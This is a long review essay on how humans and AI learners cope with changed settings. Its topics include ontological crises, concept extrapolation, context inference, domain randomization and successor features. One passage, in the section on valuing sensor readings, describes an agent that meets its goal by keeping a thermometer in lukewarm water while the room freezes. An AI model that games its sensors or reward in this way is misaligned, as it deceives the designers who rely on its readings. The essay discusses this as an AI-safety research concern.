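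Micah Carroll and colleagues showed the problem with human partners in 2019, using a version of Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen. Agents trained in self-play worked well with each other but much worse with people. An agent trained with a model that imitated human players did better with them. However, an agent that would have understood a person's convention may still fail because the person puts it in unfamiliar positions that its copies never created. Starting two copies from such positions can help separate the effect of unfamiliar positions from that of unfamiliar conventions. If the copies recover together, unfamiliar positions alone can't explain why the agent fails with people.

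These were small networks trained on a single game, so they don't show how well current language models work with people. A language model's training data describes many human conventions, but the model still has to infer which one its partner is using. Training with more varied partners can help. However, the earlier experiment with a misleading partner showed that an agent trained only with reliable partners may follow a misleading one. Designers may want an agent to adopt its partner's way of passing dishes but not the partner's habit of lying, and a reward for joint success doesn't distinguish between the two.

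### Error or commitment

Someone who keeps to the wrong side of a corridor abroad is making a mistake, since hardly anyone has a preference about which side they walk on. A diplomat in New York who pays for a garage when he could block a fire hydrant for free may not be making one. He may not have realised that the city can't punish him, or he may think that blocking a hydrant is wrong anywhere. If he thinks it is wrong, he values other people's safety and is choosing correctly by his own values. His behaviour looks irrational only if the reward function includes only his own time and money.

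The same question arises about generosity in one-off games. According to the social heuristics hypothesis, this generosity is an automatic response that people would correct if they thought about it. But someone who gives money to a stranger may understand that the stranger can't repay it.

One way to distinguish an error about the setting from a commitment is to tell people the facts. An error should disappear once the person knows how the new setting works, whereas a commitment should survive. Diplomats may have received more tickets over time because they gradually learned that they were immune, or because they knew this from the start and cared less about the rules after watching colleagues break them. To find out, researchers would have to ask new arrivals what they expect to happen if they don't pay, and ask them again later.

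The diplomats who parked illegally stopped almost as soon as the rules were enforced, so they can't have been strongly committed to doing it. Enforcement doesn't test how committed the other diplomats were to obeying the rules, since it only gave them another reason to do so. Offering them larger and larger rewards for parking illegally would be a better test, but not a conclusive one, because a habit can also persist when it has drawbacks, as it did when people kept eating stale popcorn.

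In a second experiment with 122 people, Peysakhovich and Rand let participants pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had been selfish towards a third person. People who had practised in the cooperative version paid more to punish selfishness. They had never punished on anyone else's behalf in the earlier game, so it is hard to explain this as a practised response. It suggests they had come to think that other people should cooperate with each other too. However, the two groups' ratings of how inappropriate the selfish choices were did not differ significantly, and the difference in punishment again appeared only in people who had missed at least one puzzle.

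A stronger test would be to explain the new incentives to a random half of the participants, give them time to think, and let them change their decisions. Participants should then want to change a decision if it was an error, but not if it reflected a commitment. Henrich and colleagues report that people in industrial countries who turn down money in the ultimatum game typically don't call it a mistake when interviewed, but say they had other goals. People can invent reasons afterwards, so their second decisions would be better evidence than their answers in an interview.

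Some cases may involve both a value and a prediction. An Au player who refuses a generous offer may be committed to staying out of debt to others and not want to give up that commitment. But the offer came from an anonymous player in a game that would never be repeated, so nobody could have called in the debt. The player's values may be sound, and their only mistake may be predicting that accepting the money would create an obligation.

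## When the concepts in which values are stated change

The Au player who refused a generous offer still knew what a debt was. A harder problem arises when a learner's world model no longer includes something the learner values. Learners value things as their world model describes them, and the set of things and properties the model uses in its descriptions is called its ontology. If the learner replaces the model, the new ontology may contain nothing that fits the old description.

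de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined through the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. It may now predict events in that region much better, yet have no way to work out which of the new states are good.

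The observer of the two buttons had an easier problem, because X and Y still existed after someone swapped the wires.

### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and value it accordingly. Both models have a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. For each action x, a table Tˣ holds the dynamics, and a second table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The procedure has five steps:

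1. Write down the tables of the old model (T₀ˣ and A₀) and the new one (T₁ˣ and A₁), with a utility U for each old state. Both models must use the same actions and sensor readings.
2. Start with a random map φ, which gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states, and a random map ψ in the other direction.
3. Measure how well each model can stand in for the other. Translating a new state with φ, applying the old dynamics and translating the result back with ψ should give nearly the same prediction as the new dynamics, so ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. Likewise, φT₁ˣψ should be close to T₀ˣ, A₀φ to A₁, and A₁ψ to A₀.
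4. Adjust both maps in small steps until no further step reduces the total mismatch. Repeat from other random starts and keep the best result.
5. Give each new state s the average utility of the old states o that correspond to it:

U′(s) = Σ φ(o|s) U(o), summed over o.

Suppose a new state corresponds to old state A with weight 0.8 and to old state B with weight 0.2. If A has a utility of 10 and B has a utility of 0, the new state's utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

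The mismatch in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is a probability in the original table and q is the corresponding probability obtained by translation. It is zero when the two agree and very large when the translation gives a very low probability to something that the original makes likely. Utilities are not used until step 5, so the maps depend only on how the states behave.

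De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The table shows the best map found from ten random starts. The last column, added for this report, shows the result of applying the same map to an agent that had wanted to stand in the third of the four places.

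| New place | Corresponding old place | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. But even this map fits only roughly. In the new corridor, a step right from the middle always leads to place 4. The old model, translated through the map, predicts that this step leads there 36% of the time, to the right end 50% of the time, and nowhere the other 14%. No map could fit perfectly, because the old model has too few places to distinguish all the new ones.

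### Arbitrary and unwanted answers

The last column of the table shows one arbitrary answer. In the old corridor, the third place from the left was also the place next to the right end. The procedure selects the latter, although "third from the left" is an equally natural reading of the goal.

The answer can also depend on where the search starts. De Blanc's program stopped at several different maps from different starting points, and a worse map could give different utilities. Even a perfect search can leave the answer undetermined. Let A be "the original painting hangs in the hall" and B "an exact copy hangs in the hall". If swapping A and B leaves every table of the old model unchanged, then weights of 0.2 and 0.8 fit exactly as well as 0.8 and 0.2. The new state is then worth either 8 or 2, and the procedure has no basis for choosing between them.

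With averaging, however, no new state can be worth more than the best old state or less than the worst. For example, an agent that discovers a new kind of suffering can't rate it as worse than everything in its old model.

Colthurst (2013) pointed out another problem. A robot thinks the world is a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to get as far along it as possible, so it values each position at its number. It then learns that there are really a hundred positions, ten for each old one. If each new position inherits the value of the old one it belongs to, positions 90 to 99 are all worth 9, and the robot has no reason to go past 90.

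Colthurst would prefer values that rise smoothly, such as a tenth of the position number. De Blanc's maps are probabilistic, so the weights, and therefore the values, can change gradually from one position to the next, but nothing in the procedure requires this. It fits the maps to how the states behave and does not take into account the robot's goal of getting further along the line.

Colthurst therefore wants designers to give a robot meta-preferences, which are preferences about what its values should be like. A robot might prefer smooth or simple values, as long as the values of the new positions within each old position still average to the old position's value. He admits that naming meta-preferences doesn't tell anyone how to choose them. If a robot avoids risks with one resource and then discovers another, how cautious it should be with the second depends only on what its designers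 want.

De Blanc did not claim to have solved the problem. He called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models.

### Valuing only sensor readings

An agent could avoid ontological crises by valuing only its own sensor readings, since these stay the same when it changes its explanation of them. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximizing the numbers that arrive through a reward channel.

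De Blanc rejects this solution because people build agents to change the world, and a reading is only a proxy for the change they want. An agent that values a thermometer reading of 20 degrees can succeed by keeping the thermometer in lukewarm water while the room freezes. De Blanc would rather put the goal itself into the utility function than leave it in an external system that the agent might manipulate.

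The solution also works only while the sensors stay the same. If someone moves the camera, an agent that values certain pictures will aim for a different arrangement of the room. De Blanc's own procedure also assumes fixed sensors and actions, and he left open what to do when either is replaced.

### Model splintering

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term model splintering for the breakdown of the features on which a goal is based. His remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend the old concept to the new situation. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he said that discoveries about the world and moves to a new environment lie on one continuum. It runs from easy cases, such as deciding whether a car in a new colour is still a car, to cases where physicists replace their account of what the world consists of.

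A discovery can make an agent's goal ambiguous, and so can a move to a new setting. Suppose a robot has to collect gold and has always recognised it by its colour. It may learn from a chemistry book that another yellow mineral exists, or it may travel to a place where that mineral is common. In either case, colour is no longer enough to identify gold, and the robot has to decide whether it was collecting gold or yellow things.

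But the two don't always occur together. A program that has seen only black cats and white dogs may call a white cat a dog without changing its model. Preventing this kind of error requires watching for unfamiliar surroundings, while preventing the other kind requires checking how the learner's own updates affect its goals. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the single name covers several problems that need different methods. For instance, a more detailed physics poses a different problem from a gesture that is neutral in one culture and insulting in another. Armstrong's description may well fit all these cases even if no single method solves them.

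Armstrong proposes that the learner first find several candidate continuations of a concept. In one of his examples, the training images show either two zeros, one above the other, with the label "zero", or two ones with the label "one". A person sees two features that could explain the labels, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could use hundreds, because any curve of either digit would also explain them. Unlabelled images can show which features matter. If some have a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "label by the top digit" and "label by the bottom digit". If others combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the program needs different candidates.

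Armstrong thinks the larger task is getting a good continuation onto the list at all, because most learning programs produce only one. Suppose an AI system has learned its goal from videos of happy people. The goal "make videos like these" fits the training perfectly. Armstrong believes a system with a good world model would also find "make people happy" fairly easily, though he has not proved it.

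The system then has to choose. It could ask a person, as the flight assistant might ask Alice, but Armstrong regards this as a stopgap for present systems. It could also combine the candidates cautiously, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores, which avoids plans that score very badly on one of the candidates. Suppose one plan scores 100 on the first candidate and 1 on the second, and another plan scores 20 on both. Adding the scores favours the first plan, 101 to 40, but adding their natural logarithms favours the second, 6.0 to 4.6.

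Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that some candidates are exact opposites. Someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might want it high forever, or might want it low once the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a length it has never had before. Both candidates fit all past behaviour, but they cancel out once the blockchain reaches that length. Armstrong replied that for every candidate that suddenly stops valuing something, another suddenly values it twice as much, so the average doesn't change. He also said that people would reject such reversals if asked.

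The first reply depends on which strange candidates the system includes and how much weight it gives each. The second relies on human judgment about which features are irrelevant. Both therefore require a way to rule out absurd continuations before mixing the rest, and Armstrong offers only suggestions for how to do that. He expects experiments to settle more of this than theory will.

### What toy examples leave out

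Armstrong has also argued that simple examples of ontological change can mislead. An agent that makes diamonds might have met only carbon-12, the common form of carbon, before it gets some carbon-13, whose atoms are slightly heavier. Its training fits both "carbon-13 diamonds are good" and "only carbon-12 diamonds are good", so Armstrong concludes that the question of whether carbon-13 diamonds are good has no answer, and that any formula that gives one relies on an extra assumption.

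Adding detail to the example can make it easier to decide whether carbon-13 is acceptable. If the agent makes diamonds for wedding rings, carbon-13 will do, though perhaps not if the agent also cares about purity. The agent's designers may also have views on how its goals should develop. The toy example leaves out this information, which a person would use to decide.

The same criticism applies to the corridor. An agent that wanted the third place because it had a window would look for the window and would not need a map between the two models. However, this only helps if the larger goal survives the change. The goal of making a wedding ring survives the news about carbon, but de Blanc's temperature agent had no larger goal.

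Armstrong also uses toy examples, including the pairs of digits, and told AXRP that such examples have helped to build theories in physics and philosophy. This is compatible with his criticism, because the digits are used to test whether a program can find the candidates, and a simple case can show that. In the diamond case, by contrast, the question is which candidate is right.

### Whether a value follows its object

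Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, from a website about the theory of AI safety, defends the simpler view that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. Its example is someone who values warmth in the outside world for its own sake, until scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. This person could despair that the universe contains no real heat, or could accept that the moving particles are the heat, which was in warm water all along, and go on valuing it. The article recommends the second response.

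This is advice about what to value, and facts alone don't establish it. As Arbital acknowledges, someone who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as someone who came to value moving particles.

The view is most convincing when the old model was accurate but incomplete. Suppose someone wants a particular gear in a large machine to turn once a minute, and already understands how the gear turns. Later learning what the whole machine does, or what the gear's atoms are like, gives them no reason to want anything else.

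A person who wants "this gear" to turn "once a minute" may want that particular piece of metal to turn, or whichever gear drives the piston. They don't have to decide while the same gear is both, but they do if a mechanic puts it on a shelf and fits an identical one in its place. If the machine repairs itself by replacing the gear's atoms a few at a time, it may not even be clear when the original piece of metal is gone. "Once a minute" is also ambiguous under relativity, because the time a turn takes depends on how the observer is moving.

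One response is that the person is only finding out what they valued all along. For example, someone about to send a friend money may discover that they have a stranger's account number. Their wish to send the friend money doesn't change when they correct the number.

The two cases differ because there is a fact about which account belongs to the friend. There may be no such fact about the gear if the person had never considered a replacement and nothing in their past choices bears on it. They would then have to decide the answer rather than discover it. They might choose "whichever gear drives the piston" because it is simpler than keeping track of atoms, but simplicity can't be the only consideration, since having no values would be simplest.

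The disagreement is therefore partly about how common clear cases are. Arbital accepts that someone who had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fires as one thing would face a more complicated choice. Armstrong accepts that some concepts have a single successor, but gives temperature as an example of a concept with two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of hot and cold. Most things people care about are more complicated than gears, so we should expect many of the concepts that describe them to have more than one possible successor.

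### Human rights and frozen embryos

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights dates from 1948, decades before any clinic froze a human embryo. Armstrong observes that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and everything else is mostly clear, and that some of the fiercest disputes are about embryos, for which that line is unclear.

"Every living member of the species", "everyone who has been born" and "every human who can feel" all cover the adults and children whom the declaration was meant to protect, but they differ in whether they include a frozen embryo. Averaging them, as de Blanc's procedure does, would give the embryo some fraction of a right to life, which few people on either side would accept. Locating the embryo in the new description doesn't settle the matter either. Embryologists can describe its every cell, but people who agree on the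 whole description still disagree about whether it has a right to life.

Armstrong's criticism of toy examples suggests asking what human rights are for, but people may then disagree about that instead. An embryo that can't feel has no claim yet if rights exist to prevent suffering, but it has one if they exist because every human life is valuable in itself. Armstrong mentions two practical options for borderline beings in general, to draw the boundary widely or to avoid creating such beings. A country could take the second option by limiting how many embryos clinics may produce. This would reduce the number of hard cases but not settle what the country owes to embryos that are already frozen.

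### Whether rewards alone determine values

Carrying values from one model to another assumes that those values are separate from how a model divides up the world. Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2025) questions this assumption for people and other animals. Her example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household and no longer believes in the rule against mixing meat and dairy. But when Masha plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and this can lead to a different meal than asking whether to have something spicy.

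Aronowitz opposes the view that values consist of rewards and that the division into states is only a means of pursuing them. That view is right for some machines. The designer of a robot that has to escape from mazes can fix the reward first, then choose the division that best balances the quality of the robot's plans against the computation required. The division then adds no information about what the robot values, because anyone who knows the reward and the robot's circumstances can work it out.

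People's present rewards don't fully explain how they divide up the world. Aronowitz cites a 2018 study by Gerwien and von Stutterheim in which people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers tended to mark a new event when someone changed direction, and German speakers did not, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. Aronowitz concludes from this that the divisions are themselves part of what people value, and on her account Masha is ambivalent.

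Goals also influence concepts. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) point out in *States as goal-directed concepts* that a hungry person sorts objects by whether they are edible, while a cold person sorts the same objects by whether they give off heat. This fits the idea that categories serve goals, but it doesn't rule out that some categories outlast the goals they served.

Another of Aronowitz's examples shows why the division matters. Hamza cares about birds and is buying windows. He knows that a visible coating protects birds, but he thinks only about whether to get single or double panes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coated window is worth 10 to him and an uncoated one 0, and that 60% of double-pane windows and 40% of single-pane ones are coated. Double panes are then worth 6 on average and single panes 4, so he orders double panes and leaves the rest to the shop. If he had divided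 the windows by coating, he could have chosen a coated one, worth 10. An agent's choice therefore depends on how it divides its options, as well as on its rewards and factual knowledge.

The division may not be part of Hamza's values. He may have planned badly, in which case a reminder about coatings should change his order. Aronowitz thinks that if he consistently overlooks what matters to birds, he is ambivalent about them, and could resolve this by changing either how he divides his options or how much he cares. Masha could be tested in a similar way. If she feels no reluctance to eat a cheeseburger, it seems simpler to say that she has kept an old habit of sorting food. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether people still divide their options according to values they have given up.

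## Noticing a new setting and adapting to it

Many of the learners described so far failed because they carried on as if nothing had changed. Churchill crossed Fifth Avenue as he would have crossed a London street, and the model-based robot at the fork averaged trips made with a worn motor together with trips made with a sound one. *Structuring the World*, a review of research on learning, points out that people rarely have direct information about whether the context has changed, or whether a changed context is new or familiar, so they have to infer it.

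### Inferring the context

In 2021, James Heald, Máté Lengyel and Daniel Wolpert proposed a model of how people notice a new setting and adapt to it when they learn movements. In the model, called COIN (short for contextual inference), people keep a separate memory for each context they have met, where a context is a setting that calls for its own way of moving. The model always assigns some probability to a context the person has never met.

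According to *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation*, the model works in three steps: the person infers the context, adapts, and then chooses an action. The first step uses Bayes' rule:

P(context | evidence) = P(evidence | context) × P(context) / P(evidence).

Suppose someone is about to lift a closed box. They remember light boxes that weighed 10 newtons and heavy ones that weighed 20. They think this one is probably light because of its size and texture, but when they lift it, they feel a weight of about 18 newtons. The numbers in this example are invented.

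| Context | Remembered weight | Probability before | Probability of feeling about 18 N | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light box | 10 N | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 2% |
| Heavy box | 20 N | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.036 | 93% |
| New kind of box | 15 N (a guess) | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 5% |

The products add up to 0.0386, and dividing each one by this sum gives the last column. Every weight has a modest probability in the new context because the person doesn't know what to expect there.

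According to *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework*, the person acts on an average of all the memories, weighted by the probabilities of their contexts. The first lift therefore uses 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 15 = 13.5 newtons, which is too little for a box that weighs 18. Afterwards, each memory changes in proportion to the new probability of its context. If a memory moves halfway to the felt weight when its context is certain, the heavy memory moves by 0.5 × 0.93 × (18 − 20), from 20 to about 19.1 newtons. The light memory moves by less than 0.1 newtons. If the next box looks the same, the person lifts it with about 18.7 newtons.

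A learner with a single memory of 13.5 newtons would have raised it to about 15.8, which is still too little for this box and worse than before for light ones. If the box had weighed 35 newtons, neither known context would have explained it, so nearly all the probability would have gone to the new context. The new context's memory would have received almost the whole update, and the other two would have barely changed.

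The same reasoning would help the robot at the fork, provided it had already used both a sound motor, which reaches the prize 90% of the time, and a worn one, which reaches it 50% of the time. Each miss multiplies the odds that the motor is worn by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each success multiplies them by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. If the robot starts out giving a worn motor a probability of 1%, it needs about nine typical trips with one to conclude that the motor is probably worn. If it starts at one in a million, it needs about 27. The robot that averaged all its trips needed more than 3,000.

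### Other explanations of returning memories

COIN tries to explain why a movement that people had apparently unlearned can return. In *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006) trained people to adapt their reaching, undid the training, and then held the error they experienced at zero. The adaptation partly returned. According to COIN, this happens because people with no errors to guide them fall back on the context they have met most often.

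Smith and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation that doesn't involve contexts. One process learns slowly and retains what it learns, while another learns and forgets quickly. Undoing the training might leave the slow process at 4 units and the fast one at −4, so that they cancel out. The trained movement then reappears as the fast process fades.

The two explanations are easier to tell apart by how memories fade. In *Context-Dependent Decay of Motor Memories during Skill Acquisition*, Ingram, Flanagan and Wolpert (2013) found that a memory faded most when people moved in the context where it was learned, and much less when they moved in distant contexts. Earlier models had assumed that moving in any context made all memories fade equally. The finding supports separate memories, though not Bayes' rule in particular.

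A cue might also trigger a movement through simple association, much as a tone triggers fear in a rat. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* argues for this view but acknowledges that its model doesn't account for the spontaneous return of a movement or for faster relearning the second time. In a brain-imaging study, Rezaei, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2026) found that faster relearning was associated with the return of a large-scale pattern of brain activity from the first learning. This is consistent with the brain reusing a stored memory, but it doesn't show how the brain decides which memory to use.

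### Why confidence doesn't mark the limits of expertise

Experts often recognise a situation and know what to do without working it out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in intuitive judgments, and Gary Klein, who studied experts who make them well, expected to disagree about when to trust such judgments. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed to trust them only if the environment contains reliable cues and the expert has had enough opportunity to learn those cues.

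Fire commanders usually meet both conditions. They tend to think of a single plan, imagine how it would go, and change it only if they see a problem. But even an experienced crew may never have learned the signs of danger in a skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect that information.

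Cues that are reliable in one setting can mislead in another. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests did. Researchers found that a few of the signs these nurses used were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse who moved there from an adult ward could therefore make mistakes because she had learned the adult signs well.

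Sometimes the feedback itself is misleading. Robin Hogarth called environments that teach wrong intuitions "wicked". His best example is an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and didn't wash his hands between patients. His hunches came true because he was spreading the disease, so more experience on that ward would only have made him more confident in them.

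Experts can't count on feeling doubt when they are in an unfamiliar setting. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would do well. He still felt certain after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, rather than on its quality. Someone can therefore be very confident in a wrong judgment because several weak clues repeat one another.

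Expertise can also be reliable for some tasks within a job and not others. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein suggest judging an intuition by the reliability of the environment and the expert's history of learning in it. This is good advice for choosing an adviser, but it is harder to apply to one's own intuitions, because a pedestrian who mistakenly believes he is on an ordinary street will also believe his experience is relevant.

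### Artificial agents and asking for help

Meinert and colleagues point out that researchers who study agents that keep learning commonly divide an agent's experience into separate tasks and tell it which task it faces, or at least when the task changes. The agent can use the first signal to choose its behaviour and the second to decide when to reorganise what it has learned. Good results under these conditions don't show that the agent would have noticed the change by itself. Meinert and colleagues want tests that withhold both signals and never reset the world, so that the agent has to detect task changes from its own experience.

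An agent that suspects it is somewhere new can ask a person. Suppose acting wrongly loses 100 points and asking loses 2. An agent that is 95% sure it knows the setting should ask, because acting would lose 0.05 × 100 = 5 points on average. At 99%, the expected loss is 1 point, so it should act. But if the agent is right only 90% of the time when it is 99% sure, acting loses 10 points on average, and the agent will act when it should ask. The rule depends on the agent's confidence being accurate, and confidence is least reliable in unfamiliar settings.

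Notes from earlier sessions made language-model agents less careful, and warm-up tasks made them more careful. Neither experiment measured whether the agents recognised the new task as unfamiliar. Their carefulness doesn't show this, because an agent might notice the difference and still follow its notes, or ask about everything without noticing the difference.

### Training on many settings

A learner may not need to recognise a new setting if it has trained on enough different ones. In domain randomization, developers train a policy in simulation while randomly varying quantities such as mass and friction, hoping that the real values fall within the ranges used in training.

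A wider range of conditions can make a policy less accurate if it can't tell which ones it faces. If boxes weigh anything from 10 to 20 newtons and the policy has to lift them all with the same force, its best choice of 15 newtons is wrong by 2.5 newtons on average. If the range is 5 to 25 newtons instead, the average error doubles. A policy that remembers its last few movements can do better by learning to estimate each box's weight from them and adjusting its force, which is in effect a form of context inference.

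Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *H-Zero*, varied the whole body. They trained one policy to walk with several humanoid robots, using a history of five observations and twice the usual range of random changes to masses and joints. Then they tested it in simulation on other robots. The table shows how long the policy kept going, as a share of the time limit, averaged over eight humanoids that none of these policies had trained on. (Some of the study's own averages cover different sets of robots, so these are recalculated from its results for each robot.)

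| Training | Average on the eight unseen humanoids |
|---|---|
| One humanoid | 27% |
| Two humanoids | 74% |
| Three humanoids | 75% |
| Three humanoids and a four-legged robot standing upright | 76% |
| Three humanoids, usual range of random changes | 52% |
| Three humanoids, four times the usual range | 62% |
| Three humanoids, policy also sees a description of its body | 32% |

Nearly all the gain came from adding a second body, a four-legged robot. The study's headline figure of 81% is for the version that included this robot. Adding it hardly improved the results on humanoids but let the policy control two other four-legged robots. Training on a different kind of body seems to have helped mainly with robots of that kind.

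More random variation helped up to a point and then made results worse. These comparisons are rough because the results for individual robots varied widely. One humanoid, Adam, lasted 12% of the time limit after training on two humanoids, 85% after training on three, and 17% after training on those three and the four-legged robot.

The most surprising result, in the last row, is that a policy that could see its limb lengths and masses did much worse than one that couldn't, even though this information should have helped it adapt. Lin and colleagues found that the descriptions of different robots formed separate clusters, even with strong random variation. The policy probably did worse because it had learned what to do for each of three descriptions, which didn't help it with a fourth. The world models that relied on room coordinates had a similar problem, since their training never penalized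 that reliance.

Varied training also helps a policy adapt to a new body faster. After 2,000 rounds of further training on the Adam robot, it scored 52, about as well as a policy trained from scratch for 20,000 rounds. But the initial varied training took 50,000 rounds, so developers save time only if they reuse the policy on several robots. On real robots, the policy was often jittery and drifted off course until the researchers trained it further.

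### Matched examples from different bodies

Adding more robots to the training data doesn't by itself show a learner how one body corresponds to another. In the earlier example, one arm has to bend its elbow to 107° to reach the point that a shorter arm reaches at 90°. If the two arms are recorded doing different tasks, the learner can't tell whether the angles differ because of the arms or because of the tasks. If both arms lift the same cup along the same path, the difference must come from the arms.

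In *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) tested whether such matched examples help. They started from π0.5, one of the models in the camera experiments, and trained it further on demonstrations from several robots. These included 50 demonstrations from the robot they wanted to control, but none of the test tasks. They kept the amount of data fixed and varied how diverse it was and how closely it was matched. In the closest matching, two robots did the same task with the same objects in the same way, and a program matched corresponding moments in the two recordings, even if one robot was slower.

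More diverse data raised success by 17% on average when the camera or appearance changed, but only from 42% to 44% when the robot's body changed. Matching helped much more, with an average gap of 23% between matched and unmatched data. When both sets were closely matched, policies succeeded 62% of the time with examples chosen to resemble the target robot and 64% with diverse ones. These figures hardly support the paper's conclusion that it is best to choose similar examples for a new body.

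The researchers then mixed matched examples into data from Open X-Embodiment, the large collection pooled from many laboratories. In simulation, success was 19% higher on average than with the pooled data alone. On real robots, the gain was 22.5% according to the abstract and 25% according to the main text. In another test, policies trained only on the existing BRIDGE dataset failed every time on a new robot. Policies trained on BRIDGE plus matched examples put a strawberry in a pot in up to 75% of attempts and stacked blocks in up to 65%.

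These tests used one type of model in two buildings, and the real-robot results come from only a few starting positions. Matching also takes work, because someone has to set up the same scene for both robots. But the total amount of data stayed the same, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect. The result also fits the earlier distinction between what robots can share and what each has to learn for itself, since diversity helps a robot see the cup while correspondences help it move its arm.

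### Keeping rewards and dynamics apart

The robot at the fork could adjust to a smaller prize at once if it stored the prize and the odds separately. Peter Dayan introduced a general method for keeping rewards and dynamics apart in 1993, and André Barreto and colleagues later extended it to successor features. The designer first describes the reward as a weighted sum of features:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

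where each φ measures something that happens at a step and each w says how much it is worth. For each action, the learner then stores ψ, the discounted total of each feature that it expects if it takes that action and follows its usual policy afterwards. The value is

Q(s,a) = w₁ψ₁(s,a) + w₂ψ₂(s,a) + ….

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. The river route has 4 parcels and 10 puddles, and the hill route has 3 parcels and 2 puddles. If each parcel adds 10 points, each puddle subtracts 1, and we ignore discounting, the river route is worth 40 − 10 = 30 and the hill route is worth 30 − 2 = 28. Then the robot's seals wear out, and each puddle subtracts 3 points. The river route drops to 40 − 30 = 10 and the hill route to 30 − 6 = 24, so the robot switches to the hill route without having to make extra trips first. It also doesn't have to plan each route step by step, as a robot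 with a full world model would.

The stored totals go out of date when the dynamics change. If a burst pipe floods the hill route, the robot will still expect 2 puddles there until it has gone back and counted. The totals also cover only the routes the robot has practised. If a third route would now be best, the robot can't discover it by changing the weights.

A worse failure occurs when the features depend on the setting. Suppose the robot detects puddles by looking for dark patches on the ground. On a sunny day, it scores a dry route with ten shadows as badly as a route with ten puddles. Its weights and arithmetic may be right, but its puddle detector no longer measures what the designer intended.

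Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, trained a world model on 600 recorded drives in a simulated driving game. A person then drove inside the world model for about five minutes, compared 500 pairs of clips from those drives, and said when a clip was unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on these answers, and the car used both models to plan its route. It still drove well when they changed the colour of the road or the grass alone, but much worse when they changed both. The researchers think the reward model had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass, and needed at least one of these cues.

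For small changes like this, Kazantzidis and colleagues propose updating both models with a handful of new recordings and preferences, but they didn't test this on the recoloured track. The nearest evidence is that the car still drove fairly well with a world model built from only 25 recordings, though it failed with 10. This suggests a rough world model can be good enough, but it doesn't show how many examples would be needed to correct one that has become inaccurate.

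Updating one model without the other could also cause problems. The reward model takes as input the world model's compressed summary of the picture rather than the picture itself, so if new training changes how the world model summarises a road, the old reward model may no longer recognise one. This is a small practical version of de Blanc's problem, in which an agent improves its description of the world and loses track of what it valued.

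### Using the reward to replace the senses

If the observations change but the reward function doesn't, an agent can use its reward to infer where it is. For example, a robot on a line might receive a reward equal to minus its distance from a goal. If it steps to the right and its reward drops from −5 to −6, it can infer without a camera that the goal is five steps to the left of where it started.

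Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, trained policies whose only input was the history of their own rewards and actions. An ordinary policy with full information guided them during training. In simulation, the reward-based policies reached 95% of the performance of policies that could observe the full state at moving a point to a target, 66% at balancing a pole on a cart, and 70% at driving round a track. In a separate comparison on the pole task, the reward-based policy scored 836 against 915, or 91%, so the 66% may depend on details of the training.

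These policies don't take images as input, so changing the images can't affect them. Byrd and colleagues could therefore move the driving policy from a flat view of the track to a three-dimensional one, and then to a simulated robot in scans of two real buildings, without retraining it. More usefully, they could also use it to train a second policy that did use the camera. The second policy drove around in the three-dimensional version while the reward-based policy supplied the right action for each situation. It became nearly optimal within 70,000 steps, much faster than a policy that learned from scratch, and after that it no longer needed the reward.

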